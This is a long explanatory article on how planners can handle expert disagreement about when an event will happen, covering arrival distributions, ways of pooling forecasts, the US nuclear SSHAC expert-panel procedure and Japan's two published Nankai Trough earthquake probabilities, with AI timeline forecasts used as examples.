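# Planning when experts disagree about timing: a single date or a range

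## What it means to plan around a disputed date

Planning around a disputed date means committing money or passing laws before an event that experts expect but date differently. A city on a geological fault has to decide how soon to strengthen its buildings, and a coastal authority how soon to raise its sea wall. A government has to decide when to replace the encryption that protects its records, because a large enough quantum computer would break it and nobody knows when one will exist. Forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation on a large scale, differ by a decade or two on when it will arrive. A planner can base the whole plan on one favoured date or prepare for the credible range, the full span of dates that technically defensible views support.

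### The two positions

Budgets are the plainest reason to want one date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has to steer thousands of organisations towards encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and its *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* sets fixed years for the work. By 2028 organisations should know which of their systems need replacing, by 2031 they should finish the most urgent replacements, and by 2035 they should complete the rest. The NCSC expects the work to outlast several changes of leadership in most large organisations, and it wants them to budget for the preparation as well as the replacement. A finance director can budget for 2035 more easily than for a probability curve. With a fixed year, regulators can also see who is late, and suppliers and customers whose systems must work together can change them in step. The economist Manski (2020),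 in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, considers this coordination argument and concludes that false precision has appeal in limited contexts at most. There is still demand for it. Manski recalls on VoxEU that Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for US lawmakers, expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office ever gave ranges.

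The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to consider a wide range of dates plausible. Anyone with a narrow range must think that equally informed peers have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. A planner who accepts a wide range can also hedge by taking measures that limit the loss if a less favoured date proves right. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but who carries on as before because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. The mayor has used uncertainty as permission to plan for the convenient outcome. Ord thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, at least for AI, because he expects the doubt to last until the event happens.

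These positions conflict less than they appear to. The NCSC's 2035 is a planning date, the date by which a plan must be ready, and need not be when anyone expects the event. An organisation can derive a single planning date from a range. The real dispute is over planners who act as if the event will come in the favoured year. A wide range also doesn't require anyone to spread effort evenly across it. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Broad Timelines*, accepts the wide distribution but still thinks most people should work on the early dates. That can be consistent, for instance if being caught unprepared is far worse than being ready too soon.

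### Reading an arrival distribution

A forecaster can give an arrival distribution instead of a single year. The distribution assigns a probability to each possible date of the event and to the possibility that it never happens. Adding up the probabilities from today to some date *t* gives the cumulative form, F(*t*), the chance that the event happens by *t*. F never falls as *t* gets later, and it levels off below 100 percent if the forecaster assigns some probability to "never".

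The 10th percentile is the date at which F reaches 10%, and the median is the date at which it reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so there is a 20% chance that arrival falls outside it. The mode is the most likely date, where F rises fastest.

The following example illustrates the terms. Three invented experts, A, B and C, forecast when the same event will happen. Each divides 100 percent probability among five periods, counted in years from now.

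| Expert | 0–5 (%) | 5–10 (%) | 10–20 (%) | 20–40 (%) | After 40, or never (%) | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 31.4 | after 40 |

The last three columns assume that probability is spread evenly within each period. For B, F is 40 percent at year 10 and 70 percent at year 20, so the median is a third of the way from year 10 to year 20, at 10 + 10 × (50 − 40)/30 = 13.3 years. The same calculation for C gives 20 + 20 × (50 − 30)/35 = 31.4 years. A reaches 50 percent exactly at year 5. C's 90th percentile has no definite value because 35 percent of C's probability lies beyond year 40, with no detail on how it is distributed.

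Planners can use the distribution by comparing it with a measure's lead time, which is how long the measure takes from decision to effect. Suppose a government starts a measure today with a lead time of ten years. The chance that it is ready before the event is 1 − F(10), which is 30 percent for A, 60 percent for B and 90 percent for C. In the Forethought essay, Ord makes the same calculation for his own work. A book needs about five years to have real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The risk of being too late therefore removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value, which is less than he had once assumed.

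### Why the mode, the median and the mean come apart

All three invented forecasts have a long late tail, as do the AI forecasts that Ord collects, because an event that has not happened yet has an earliest possible date, today, but no latest one. In a distribution with this shape, the mode normally comes first, then the median, then the mean.

B's median date is later than the mode. B gives 3 percent a year to the first five years, 5 percent a year to the next five, 3 percent a year to the second decade and 1 percent a year from then to year 40. Because the periods differ in length, the mode is found by comparing probability per year. It lies between years 5 and 10, even though the period from 10 to 20 holds more probability in total. B puts much less probability before the peak than after it, so only 40 percent has accumulated by year 10 and the median must come later.

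The mean is the average date, with each date weighted by its probability. Half the probability lies on each side of B's median, but the earliest possible arrival is 13.3 years before it and some late arrivals are 50 years or more after it, so the mean is later than the median. If arrivals beyond year 40 come at year 60 on average, B's mean is 18.75 years. If they come at year 100 on average, the mean rises to 22.75 years and the median stays the same. The same change raises C's mean from about 35 years to 49. If there is any chance that the event never happens, the mean has no finite value, which is a good reason to prefer medians for events of this kind.

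The ordering is a rule of thumb, and von Hippel (2005) corrects textbooks that state it without conditions. It can fail when the data take only a few separate values, or when one side of the distribution is longer but the other holds more of the probability. It can also fail when there are several peaks, which matters for disputed dates because a forecaster may think that present methods will either succeed within five years or fail for a generation. Such a forecast has two peaks, and if the later one is tall and narrow, the mode can fall after both the median and the mean.

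Curves with a single peak follow the order of mode, median, mean more reliably. In *Extensions of true skewness for unimodal distributions*, Kovchegov, Negrón and colleagues (2022) prove that the median comes before the mean for any density that never rises and somewhere falls. A's forecast has that shape if A spreads the last 5 percent thinly. The paper also lists the log-normal and the gamma, two common choices for waiting times, among the curves already known to follow the full order. Its counterexample is the Weibull curve with a shape parameter between 3.44 and 3.60, which has positive skew but the reverse order. This exception hardly matters to a planner because the three values almost coincide at 3.44, as von Hippel notes.

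Real forecasts can be more lopsided than B's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to the Forethought essay, its mode is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A newspaper could defensibly print either 2028 or 2030 as "his date", but readers would learn almost nothing about how wide his range is.

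### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts who name different dates may be talking about different events. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is for the threshold just quoted. Ord's median of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if its goals went against human interests and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Readers can't tell from the medians alone how much of the eight-year gap is due to timing and how much to the different thresholds. The summary of a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists this confusion among the common errors. It is also the easiest to fix, since someone can give both forecasters the same definition and ask again.

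Experts may also hold different evidence. They come from different fields, each with its own data and tested rules of thumb. Sharing what they know ought to narrow the gap between their estimates, but it may not close it. Ord doubts that any one person is well placed to judge all of that evidence.

The hardest disagreements to resolve are about how to model the same evidence. One analyst may extend a rising curve of past progress, while another expects it to flatten when some input runs short. If both models fit every observation to date, analysts can't settle the disagreement by studying the record more carefully. They need later observations, which for some events will come too late to help.

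Disagreement of this last kind is one source of what planners call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot use nearly the same wording in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, and also include disagreement over the probabilities from which an analysis starts. Planners can face deep uncertainty even when they agree about dates. Two ministries could accept the same probability distribution for an arrival date and still not agree on a plan, because one cares most about lives lost in an early disaster and the other about money wasted on a late one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great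 Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty the usual reliance on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

A, B and C disagree about the date, but each holds a definite distribution. A planner with defensible grounds for weighting the three distributions can combine them into one, which forecasters call pooling, and then use ordinary decision methods. The uncertainty is deep when the parties cannot agree on the weights either.

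### What a single median throws away

B puts the chance of arrival within ten years at 40 percent, and A puts it at 70 percent. A planner who keeps only B's median of 13.3 years would overlook this risk and think a measure with a ten-year lead time is safe, with three years to spare.

A planner who relies on A's median makes the opposite mistake. If the event is due in five years, the ten-year measure looks pointless and the planner cancels it, although even A's forecast gives a 30 percent chance that it would have been ready in time. A planner who relies on C's median seems able to wait until year 20 to begin and still finish in year 30, just before the event. But the chance that the event arrives by year 30 is 47.5 percent under C's forecast, 80 percent under B's and 90 percent under A's.

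Each planner loses, among other things, the range of dates within the chosen expert's own forecast, and that loss would matter even if the other two experts did not exist. Ord estimates that Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome with about a one-in-three chance.

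Planning around a single date also rules out some options. As Manski points out, someone who acts as if one state of the world were certain will never gather more information, since there is nothing left to learn, and will never divide resources between measures suited to different states. Yet A, B and C might all support a modest research programme or a split between quick and slow measures.

Manski does work out when planning on one assumption is harmless. Score the result of every plan from 0 to 1. Let α be the probability of the assumed state, w* the score of the best plan in that state and w′ the score of the runner-up. The planner knows nothing about how either plan would do otherwise. At worst the favoured plan scores 0 in all other states, and at best the runner-up scores 1 there. So the most that a full analysis could add to the expected score is

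α·w′ + (1 − α) − α·w*,

or nothing, if that figure is negative. Because w* − w′ cannot exceed 1, the figure can fall to zero only when α is at least one half. If each period in the table counts as a state, only A's first five years reach that level, and only just. B's likeliest period holds 30 percent, and C's two likeliest hold 35 percent each. The bound assumes the worst about the favoured plan, which may do better in practice. But a planner who takes B or C seriously cannot know that without looking at the other dates, and the remaining excuse for not looking is the effort of the analysis. For a sea wall or a national change of encryption, that effort is probably small beside the cost of the measure itself.

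## Turning many expert opinions into one range

### Why disagreement should widen the range

A planner who finds C the most convincing of the three invented experts still has to decide how to treat A's estimate. C gives the event a 3 percent chance of happening within five years, and A gives it 50 percent. If A has seen the same evidence and is just as good at judging it, the planner needs another reason to prefer C. Finding C's argument more persuasive is a weak reason for someone who knows less about the subject than either expert.

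Philosophers use the term "epistemic peers" for people who are equally informed and equally able. In a common example, two normally reliable friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill and get different figures. On the conciliatory view, each friend should become much less confident and treat the two figures as about equally likely to be right. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that one friend may have calculated correctly, and that a sound calculation remains a good reason for its result even when someone disputes it. That may help the friend who got it right, but not a planner, who hasn't done the calculation and has to judge from outside which expert made the mistake. Ord's case for a wide range, in the Forethought essay, rests on a similar symmetry between people who disagree.

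There are two ways to give weight to a peer's forecast of a date. A and C could average their medians and settle on year 18, which neither of them thinks especially likely. Or the planner could treat each forecast as equally likely to be the better one, which makes the chance of arrival within five years 26.5 percent. The argument from peers supports the second method, because it concerns who is right and gives no reason to think the truth lies between their dates.

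Experts are seldom equally reliable. One may have seen better data, and another may have a long record of accurate forecasts. Such differences are good reason for unequal weights, but an expert needs an extraordinary advantage to deserve all the weight. Even if the planner gives C 80 percent of the weight and A and B 10 percent each, the chance of arrival within ten years is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent on C's forecast alone, and the 10th percentile moves from year 10 to about year 5.5.

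A good forecasting record is a strong reason to trust an expert only if it comes from questions like the present one. Twenty years of good inflation forecasts are little evidence that someone can forecast progress in quantum computing. Experts may also make the same errors. If ten of them rely on one dataset, a planner who treats their opinions as independent will be too confident in whatever they agree on.

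### Deciding which views are credible

A planner must also decide whose views to include. Including everyone with an opinion may produce a range too wide to be useful. Regulators of nuclear power in the United States faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when two large studies of earthquake hazard at plants in the central and eastern states gave markedly different results. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) reports the committee's conclusion that such differences commonly came from how the studies had used their experts. The committee published its procedure in 1997, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* restated it in 2018.

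A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, or PSHA, estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength, rather than forecasting a date. Designers of nuclear plants generally need to know the strength of shaking that has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded in a year. The difficulty is much the same as with disputed dates, because observations are few, several models fit them, and someone has to make one decision. Budnitz and colleagues thought their principles would apply just as well to volcanoes, floods and climate change.

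The procedure begins by defining roles. Resource experts present data without arguing for an interpretation. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it under questioning. A technical integration team listens to both, then builds the model the study will use. One person may fill several roles but must announce each switch. A team member who has argued for a model must then return to judging it impartially. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some people who made this switch ended up advising against the adoption of their own models. The sponsor pays for the study and may watch the workshops but may not steer the technical work.

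Separating the roles of proponent and evaluator matters because the best-known experts may be poor judges of a dispute in which they have taken a side. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) observes that quite a few earth scientists made their names by proving others wrong. Such people do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

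The next step is evaluation, in which the team gathers all the data, models and methods that could affect the result, including ones its members dislike. In the more demanding studies, it holds at least three workshops. The first deals with data. At the second, advocates of rival models debate the same questions, and the team's leader makes sure the team also hears the views of anyone who could not attend. At the third, the team presents its preliminary model for criticism. The guidelines also include precautions against anchoring, the habit of staying too close to the first number one sees. Analysts present early results only in relative terms, so nobody knows whether the site looks dangerous or safe. The team also avoids writing up its preliminary model in detail, because people who have done that work become reluctant to change the model.

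In the integration stage, the team has to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs between the lowest and highest defensible values. The Commission requires the team to leave out any view it considers indefensible. Giving such a view a small weight just to seem inclusive adds complexity and can affect the result in ways nobody foresaw. But people tend to understate their uncertainty, and the published models may all happen to lie close together. The team may therefore need to build new models, and its range can extend beyond every view in the literature.

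Budnitz and colleagues had handled extreme views differently. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this view a fifth of the total. But if the panel agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, the person combining the forecasts could give it a weight of 1 in 100. Now suppose one of five forecasters is certain that an event will come within a year. Equal weights make the combined chance for that year at least 20 percent, while a weight of 1 in 100 under the 1998 rule makes it at least 1 percent. Under the 2018 rule, if the team finds the fifth view indefensible, the combined chance depends entirely on the other four forecasters.

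A team that is wrong about which views are indefensible could exclude the one correct view. Documentation and peer review guard against this. The team must justify its weights and exclusions in writing, in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. A separate panel follows the project from the start, comments in writing after each workshop and receives written answers. Its members do not have to agree with the final model, but the study is complete only when they confirm in a closing letter that the team considered the relevant material and gave adequate reasons.

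All these features apply at each of four levels of effort. A very small team with reviewers can do a Level 1 study. At Level 3, a single larger team runs the full series of workshops. At Level 4, several experts or teams each build a model, and a facilitator combines the models.

### Logic trees

A team can organise its disagreements with a logic tree. Each branching point represents one disputed question, and each branch from it is one possible answer, with a weight. The weights at a branching point add up to 1. The team multiplies the weights along a complete path through the tree to get the weight of that path.

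In an invented example, a port wants to know when its harbour wall will be too low. Its advisers disagree about how fast the sea will rise and how fast the ground will sink, and they treat the two questions as independent.

| Rise of the sea | Sinking of the ground | Weight of the path | Year in which the wall is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (0.4) | Fast (0.3) | 0.12 | 15 |
| Fast (0.4) | Slow (0.7) | 0.28 | 25 |
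| Slow (0.6) | Fast (0.3) | 0.18 | 30 |
| Slow (0.6) | Slow (0.7) | 0.42 | 50 |

The probabilities add up to 12 percent by year 15, 40 percent by year 25 and 58 percent by year 30. The 10th percentile is therefore year 15 and the median is year 30, although the path with the most weight ends in year 50.

This method assigns weights to answers rather than to people. The advisers may find that they agree about the sea and differ only about the ground, so the port knows which measurement to pay for. Analysts can also change one branch at a time to see which scientific disputes affect the result, and some turn out to make no difference to the decision.

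PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of four nuclear sites in Switzerland, had 10²⁶ combinations of branches. But a tree with many branches does not necessarily produce a wide range, because the models on those branches may give nearly the same answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes this point about the published equations for ground shaking. Similarly, twenty forecasters who all extend the same trend line may give a planner nearly the same date.

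### Keeping the range up to date

A study reflects what its team knew at the time, so the Commission also explains how to tell when one is out of date. Analysts first carry out a new Level 1 study with the latest information and compare it with the old one on six points: the data and methods available, the inputs to the calculation, the calculated hazard, the reasons behind it, the shaking the plant was designed for, and any risk targets. They compare the reasons separately because the calculated hazard can stay the same even when the earlier reasons for it no longer hold.

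After the comparison, the owner may replace the whole study, revise the part that new information affects, adapt a regional study to a particular site, correct a clerical error, or leave the study unchanged. The Department of Energy requires a review of its nuclear facilities at least every ten years, even if nothing seems to have changed.

Revising an expert assessment can take a lot of work. In 1996, ten experts selected from 70 candidates completed a study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site chosen for burying radioactive waste. In the late 1990s, aerial magnetic surveys suggested that unknown volcanic centres might lie under the sediment to the west. The authorities agreed to more surveys, drilling and dating of rocks. A panel of eight then made completely new assessments and finished in 2008. According to Hanks and colleagues, this update alone took four years, including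 a one-year pause for drilling.

### Criticism and experience

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the original 1997 procedure. In its *Summary and Conclusions*, the review panel praised the care taken in choosing experts and guiding their discussions. One of the procedure's central tasks was for evaluators to represent the views that the whole informed technical community would hold if it had taken part in the study. Budnitz and colleagues defended this aim by arguing that experts who disagree about the science can often agree on a fair picture of their disagreement. The panel, however, was not sure that experts could assess the views of a whole community across so many issues.

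I think the panel had the better of that argument.

 

The community was hypothetical, because its members had not seen the project's data or joined its discussions. Under the 2018 guidelines, the team judges which interpretations are defensible, so it no longer has to guess what colleagues outside the project would think.

The National Academies panel also found some of the statistical methods more sophisticated than the data warranted. It recommended treating the committee's formulas for combining opinions as examples, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid. It thought simpler methods would suit less critical buildings, since the full procedure was costly. For the same reason, simpler methods suit most planners with a disputed date, though they can still adopt the procedure's separation of roles and its rule that every exclusion needs a written reason.

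Nobody has confirmed from experience that the procedure captures the right range, and the Commission accepts that no quantitative test can prove it. Hanks and colleagues point out that the only real check would be to repeat a study with different experts, which nobody had done by 2009. Even then, the second group might not be very different from the first, because only five or six people in the United States stood out as leaders in estimating ground motion, and they had appeared repeatedly in major studies for 20 years or more.

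The far ends of a range deserve particular suspicion. When analysts extended the Yucca Mountain earthquake study to shaking with a 1 in 100 million chance per year, they obtained extremely large ground motions. In response, the Swiss study set maximum values. For dates, too, a 1 percent chance of arrival next month may come from the shape of the curve someone chose, with little evidence behind it.

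### Combining the forecasts

A planner often has only the experts' finished distributions and no way to build a common model. Several formulas can then combine the distributions. In each, *w*ᵢ is the weight of expert *i*, and the weights add up to 1.

The linear pool averages the probabilities at each date:

F(*t*) = *w*₁F₁(*t*) + … + *w*ₙFₙ(*t*).

Ord suggests combining the views of three well-known AI forecasters in a "mixture", a simple average of their probability distributions. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* describes this kind of averaging as the most widely used procedure.

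A planner can instead average the dates at each percentile. If Qᵢ(*p*) is the date by which expert *i* expects the event with probability *p*, the combined date is

Q(*p*) = *w*₁Q₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙQₙ(*p*).

The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight:

f(*t*) = *k* × f₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × … × fₙ(*t*)^*w*ₙ,

where *k* brings the total back to 100 percent. If any expert with a positive weight gives a period no chance at all, the pool gives it none either. One overconfident expert can thus veto an early date.

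*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes another option, taking the middle value of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each date. The next table applies all four methods to A, B and C with equal weights. For the logarithmic pool, "after 40, or never" counts as one outcome.

| Method | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | Chance within 5 years (%) | Chance within 10 years (%) |
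|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.2 | 14.6 | 23 | 40 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1 | 15.7 | 16 | 35 |
| Average of percentiles | 4.8 | 16.6 | 11 | 29 |
| Middle cumulative probability | 3.3 | 13.3 | 15 | 40 |

The first row averages each column of the original forecasts. The three experts give the first five years probabilities of 50, 15 and 3 percent, which average 22.7 percent. If that probability is spread evenly over the five years, the cumulative probability reaches 10 percent after 5 × 10/22.7 = 2.2 years. Averaging percentiles instead takes the mean of the experts' 10th percentiles of 1, 3.3 and 10 years, which is 4.8 years. The last row matches B's forecast because B lies between the other two experts at every date.

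The linear pool and the average of percentiles differ by two years at the median, or about 14 percent, but at the 10th percentile the average's date is more than twice as far away. The linear pool reaches 10 percent by year 2.2, with over 7 of those 10 percentage points coming from A alone, and C's doubts do not reduce A's contribution. In the average of percentiles, C's date of 10 years has the same weight as A's date of 1 year, which makes the result later. A planner whose measure takes four years would see a substantial risk under the linear pool but consider the measure fairly safe under the average of percentiles.

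Averaging percentiles can also fail when an expert thinks the event might never happen. If C gave the event more than a 10 percent chance of never happening, C's 90th percentile would be infinite, and so would the average, whatever A and B thought. The linear pool averages C's probability of "never" with A's and B's.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging percentiles give the same mean, but averaging percentiles always gives the lower variance. Suppose one expert is sure the event will come between years 4 and 6, and another is sure it will come between years 24 and 26. Averaging their percentiles puts it between years 14 and 16, which both consider impossible, while the linear pool keeps both periods. With averaged percentiles, the width of the combined range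 is the average width of the individual ranges, so disagreement between the experts doesn't widen it.

Whether to average the experts' percentiles depends on why the experts differ. If they share a model and differ only through small errors of judgment, the errors partly cancel and a compromise date makes sense. If one expects present methods to succeed and another expects them to fail, a compromise date describes neither outcome. Many disputes about dates are of the second kind, and for those the linear pool is the safer default.

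### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Equal weights also need justification. Budnitz and colleagues accept them only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Their workshops were partly meant to create those conditions by giving every expert the same data and arguments.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model tests the experts instead. Each expert gives percentiles, typically the 5th, 50th and 95th, for a set of questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 percent of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest. The calibration score *C*ᵢ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large by chance. An information score *I*ᵢ rewards narrow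 ranges. The weights are then

*w*ᵢ proportional to *C*ᵢ × *I*ᵢ if *C*ᵢ is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a minimum standard of calibration. An expert cannot easily buy weight with narrow ranges, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually vary much less. The analyst applies the weights to the experts' distributions and not to their percentiles, as TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles* explains, so the result is still a linear pool.

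Suppose A, B and C have calibration scores of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.2 and information scores of 2, 1 and 1.5, and that α is 0.05. A then gets no weight, B gets 57 percent and C gets 43 percent. The pool's 10th percentile moves from 2.2 years to 5.0, and its median from 14.6 to 18.9. The planner has to be confident that A's failure on the test questions is a reason to discount A's forecast of this event, because dropping A removes most of the early risk from the pool.

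The passage of time also provides some evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose five years pass without the event. A had given that outcome a 50 percent chance, B 85 percent and C 97 percent. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule reduces A's weight to 22 percent and raises C's to 42 percent. A's forecast still counts toward the pooled estimate, which gives a 22 percent chance that the event will arrive in the next five years.

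### How accurate experts' ranges are

The same kind of test question can reveal overconfidence. If an expert gives a 90 percent range for each of ten quantities and four of the true values fall outside their ranges, the ranges are probably too narrow. A well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3 percent of the time.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* applies a test of this sort to data from 49 expert studies done after 2006, comparing averaged percentiles with linear pools that use equal or performance-based weights. Averaging percentiles gave the most informative ranges but was less accurate statistically. The test would reject its accuracy at the 5 percent level in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three rejections expected if the ranges had been accurate throughout.

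The averaged ranges often miss, which also suggests indirectly that many of the individual experts' ranges were too narrow, because averaging keeps their average width and should remove some of the errors in where the experts centred them. This does not give a hit rate for any one expert or show how far a planner should widen a particular forecast.

By contrast, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging percentiles did better than averaging probabilities for growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. This held whether averaging probabilities gave overconfident or underconfident forecasts. Averaging probabilities, also called the linear pool, can produce a range that is too wide. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that its own method is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and themselves well calibrated.

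The economic result probably applies less to rare events. Forecasters of growth and inflation work with similar data and regularly learn how accurate they were. People who forecast the first large quantum computer or the next great earthquake get almost no such feedback, and they often disagree about the underlying model. For a planner who would suffer badly from an early arrival, an average that removes much of the early risk is also more dangerous than one that overstates it.

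No formula can correct an error that all the experts share, since even the linear pool widens the range only where they differ. A planner also need not publish a single combined figure. Japan's earthquake committee gave two probabilities for one earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, instead of pooling them.

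## Japan's two probabilities for one Nankai Trough earthquake

Planners have relied on a most likely time for an earthquake before. Moderate earthquakes shook Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast the next one for about 1988 and gave it a 95 percent chance of coming by 1993. It came in September 2004. The error did little harm because the main preparation was a dense network of instruments, which was still running when the earthquake came.

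Japan once planned around a date that it expected to learn at short notice. A great earthquake off its Pacific coast in 1944 had stopped short of Suruga Bay, and seismologists came to fear that the unbroken section, Tokai, could rupture at any time. A 1978 law assumed that instruments would detect signs of the earthquake hours or days ahead. The prime minister would then declare a warning, and in the danger area trains would stop and schools would close. The earthquake did not happen, and no warning was declared. In 2017 the government accepted that scientists could not make such a definite forecast and switched to looser advisories for the whole coast, although it did not repeal the law. It issued the first advisory in August 2024, according to Kyodo News' *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (2025). Even the strongest alert now means only about a 10 percent chance of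 a great earthquake in the following week, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Japan Raises Nankai Trough Earthquake Probability* (2026).

### One published figure, then two

Tokai is the eastern end of the Nankai Trough, a 700-kilometre trench where the Philippine Sea plate slides under Japan by a few centimetres a year. The trough has probably had at least nine cycles of great earthquakes since 684, and the last cycle ended with a pair in 1944 and 1946. The government's Earthquake Research Committee publishes the chance of another within 30 years, which was 60–70 percent in 2013 and rose as more years passed without one. In January 2025 the published figure went from "70–80 percent" to "about 80 percent". The change came from rounding, as the Japan Meteorological Agency (2025) explained in *On the Earthquake Probabilities in Long-Term Evaluations*. The unrounded range had moved from 74–81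 percent to 75–82 percent, according to AFP's *Japan 'megaquake' probability up to 82%* (2025).

The committee had had a second estimate since 2013, when a simpler model gave only 10–30 percent. It could not say which model was better. It printed the higher figure in its main text because the 2001 edition had used the same method, and put the lower one in the explanatory notes. For the next twelve years, it gave only the higher figure a yearly update. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2025), the committee's parent body, describes this history in summary slides for the revision that followed.

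Critics questioned the data behind that estimate, and members of parliament raised the missing lower figure. In September 2025 the Earthquake Research Committee put both figures in the main text of its *Long-Term Evaluation of Seismic Activity along the Nankai Trough* (2025), a partial revision of the second edition. One model now gives "about 60–90 percent or higher" and the other "20–50 percent". The committee had recalculated the risk from the same few earthquakes. Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) notes that no new ground movement prompted the change.

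These are ranges of a probability, not of dates. Each model has settings that nobody knows exactly, so the committee ran it with many plausible settings and got a range of probabilities. Each published range is a 70 percent credible interval, so even if the model is right, there is a 30 percent chance that the correct probability lies outside it. The models' averages are about 70 percent and about 40 percent. The committee uses "90 percent or higher" for anything from 94.5 percent up.

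### How the two models work

In both models strain builds up where the plates lock together, and an earthquake releases it. The plain version, the Brownian passage time model, assumes that strain rises at a steady average rate, with random disturbances, until it reaches a fixed limit. The earthquake then resets it to the same starting level. The waiting time *t* between earthquakes has the density

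f(*t*) = √(μ / (2πα²*t*³)) × exp(−(*t* − μ)² / (2α²μ*t*)),

where μ is the average interval and α measures the scatter around it. By January 2025, 79 years had passed since the last earthquake. If F is the cumulative form of f, the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years is

[F(109) − F(79)] / [1 − F(79)].

The division removes the possibility that the earthquake came earlier, since everyone knows it did not.

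The plain model uses only the dates of past earthquakes. The committee used the six since 1361, a period for which it thinks the records are complete. The gaps between them range from about 90 to about 150 years, and the resulting estimates are μ = 117 years and α = 0.20. Those values give a 37 percent chance, close to the committee's average over all plausible settings.

The slip-size dependent model also assumes that a larger earthquake releases more strain, so more time passes before the next one. It measures size by the uplift *u* at Murotsu, a port near the tip of Cape Muroto in Shikoku, where the land rises suddenly in a great earthquake and sinks slowly in between. The average interval becomes μ = β*u*, where β is the number of years the port takes to sink by one unit of height. The scatter also depends on the uplift, through α² = βγ²/*u*, where γ is the strength of the random disturbances.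 If every earthquake were the same size, the two models would be identical.

The second model's estimates for the present interval, μ = 96 years and α = 0.17, give a 77 percent chance, above the committee's average of about 70. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the average interval, μ. With μ at 96 years and the scatter, α, left at 0.20, the chance would still be 72 percent. The average interval, counted from 1946, ends around 2042 in the second model and around 2063 in the other.

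How much this matters depends on how far ahead one looks.

| Years from January 2025 | Slip-size dependent model | Plain model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0–40% | 0.07–9% |
| 20 | 20–80% | 6–30% |
| 30 | 60–90% or higher | 20–50% |
| 40 | 80–90% or higher | 40–70% |
| 50 | about 90% or higher | 60–90% |

The committee observes that the two models' probability ranges overlap for periods of 10, 20 and 50 years, but not for 30 or 40. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for the customary 30-year headline figure.

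### The harbour records

The higher figure depends on three uplifts at one port. The main evidence for the 1707 uplift is a set of harbour depths in the papers of the Kubono family, who served as port officials. Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano argued in 2024 that these and other records are consistent with an uplift of 1.4 to 2.4 metres. Earlier work had used 1.8 metres. The officials may have used either of two measuring rods, and they recorded the later depth about 50 years after the earthquake, by which time the ground may have shifted again and workers may have altered the harbour. A second chronicle gives 2.1 to 2.4 metres, apparently from hearsay. Other researchers dispute parts of the 2024 argument.

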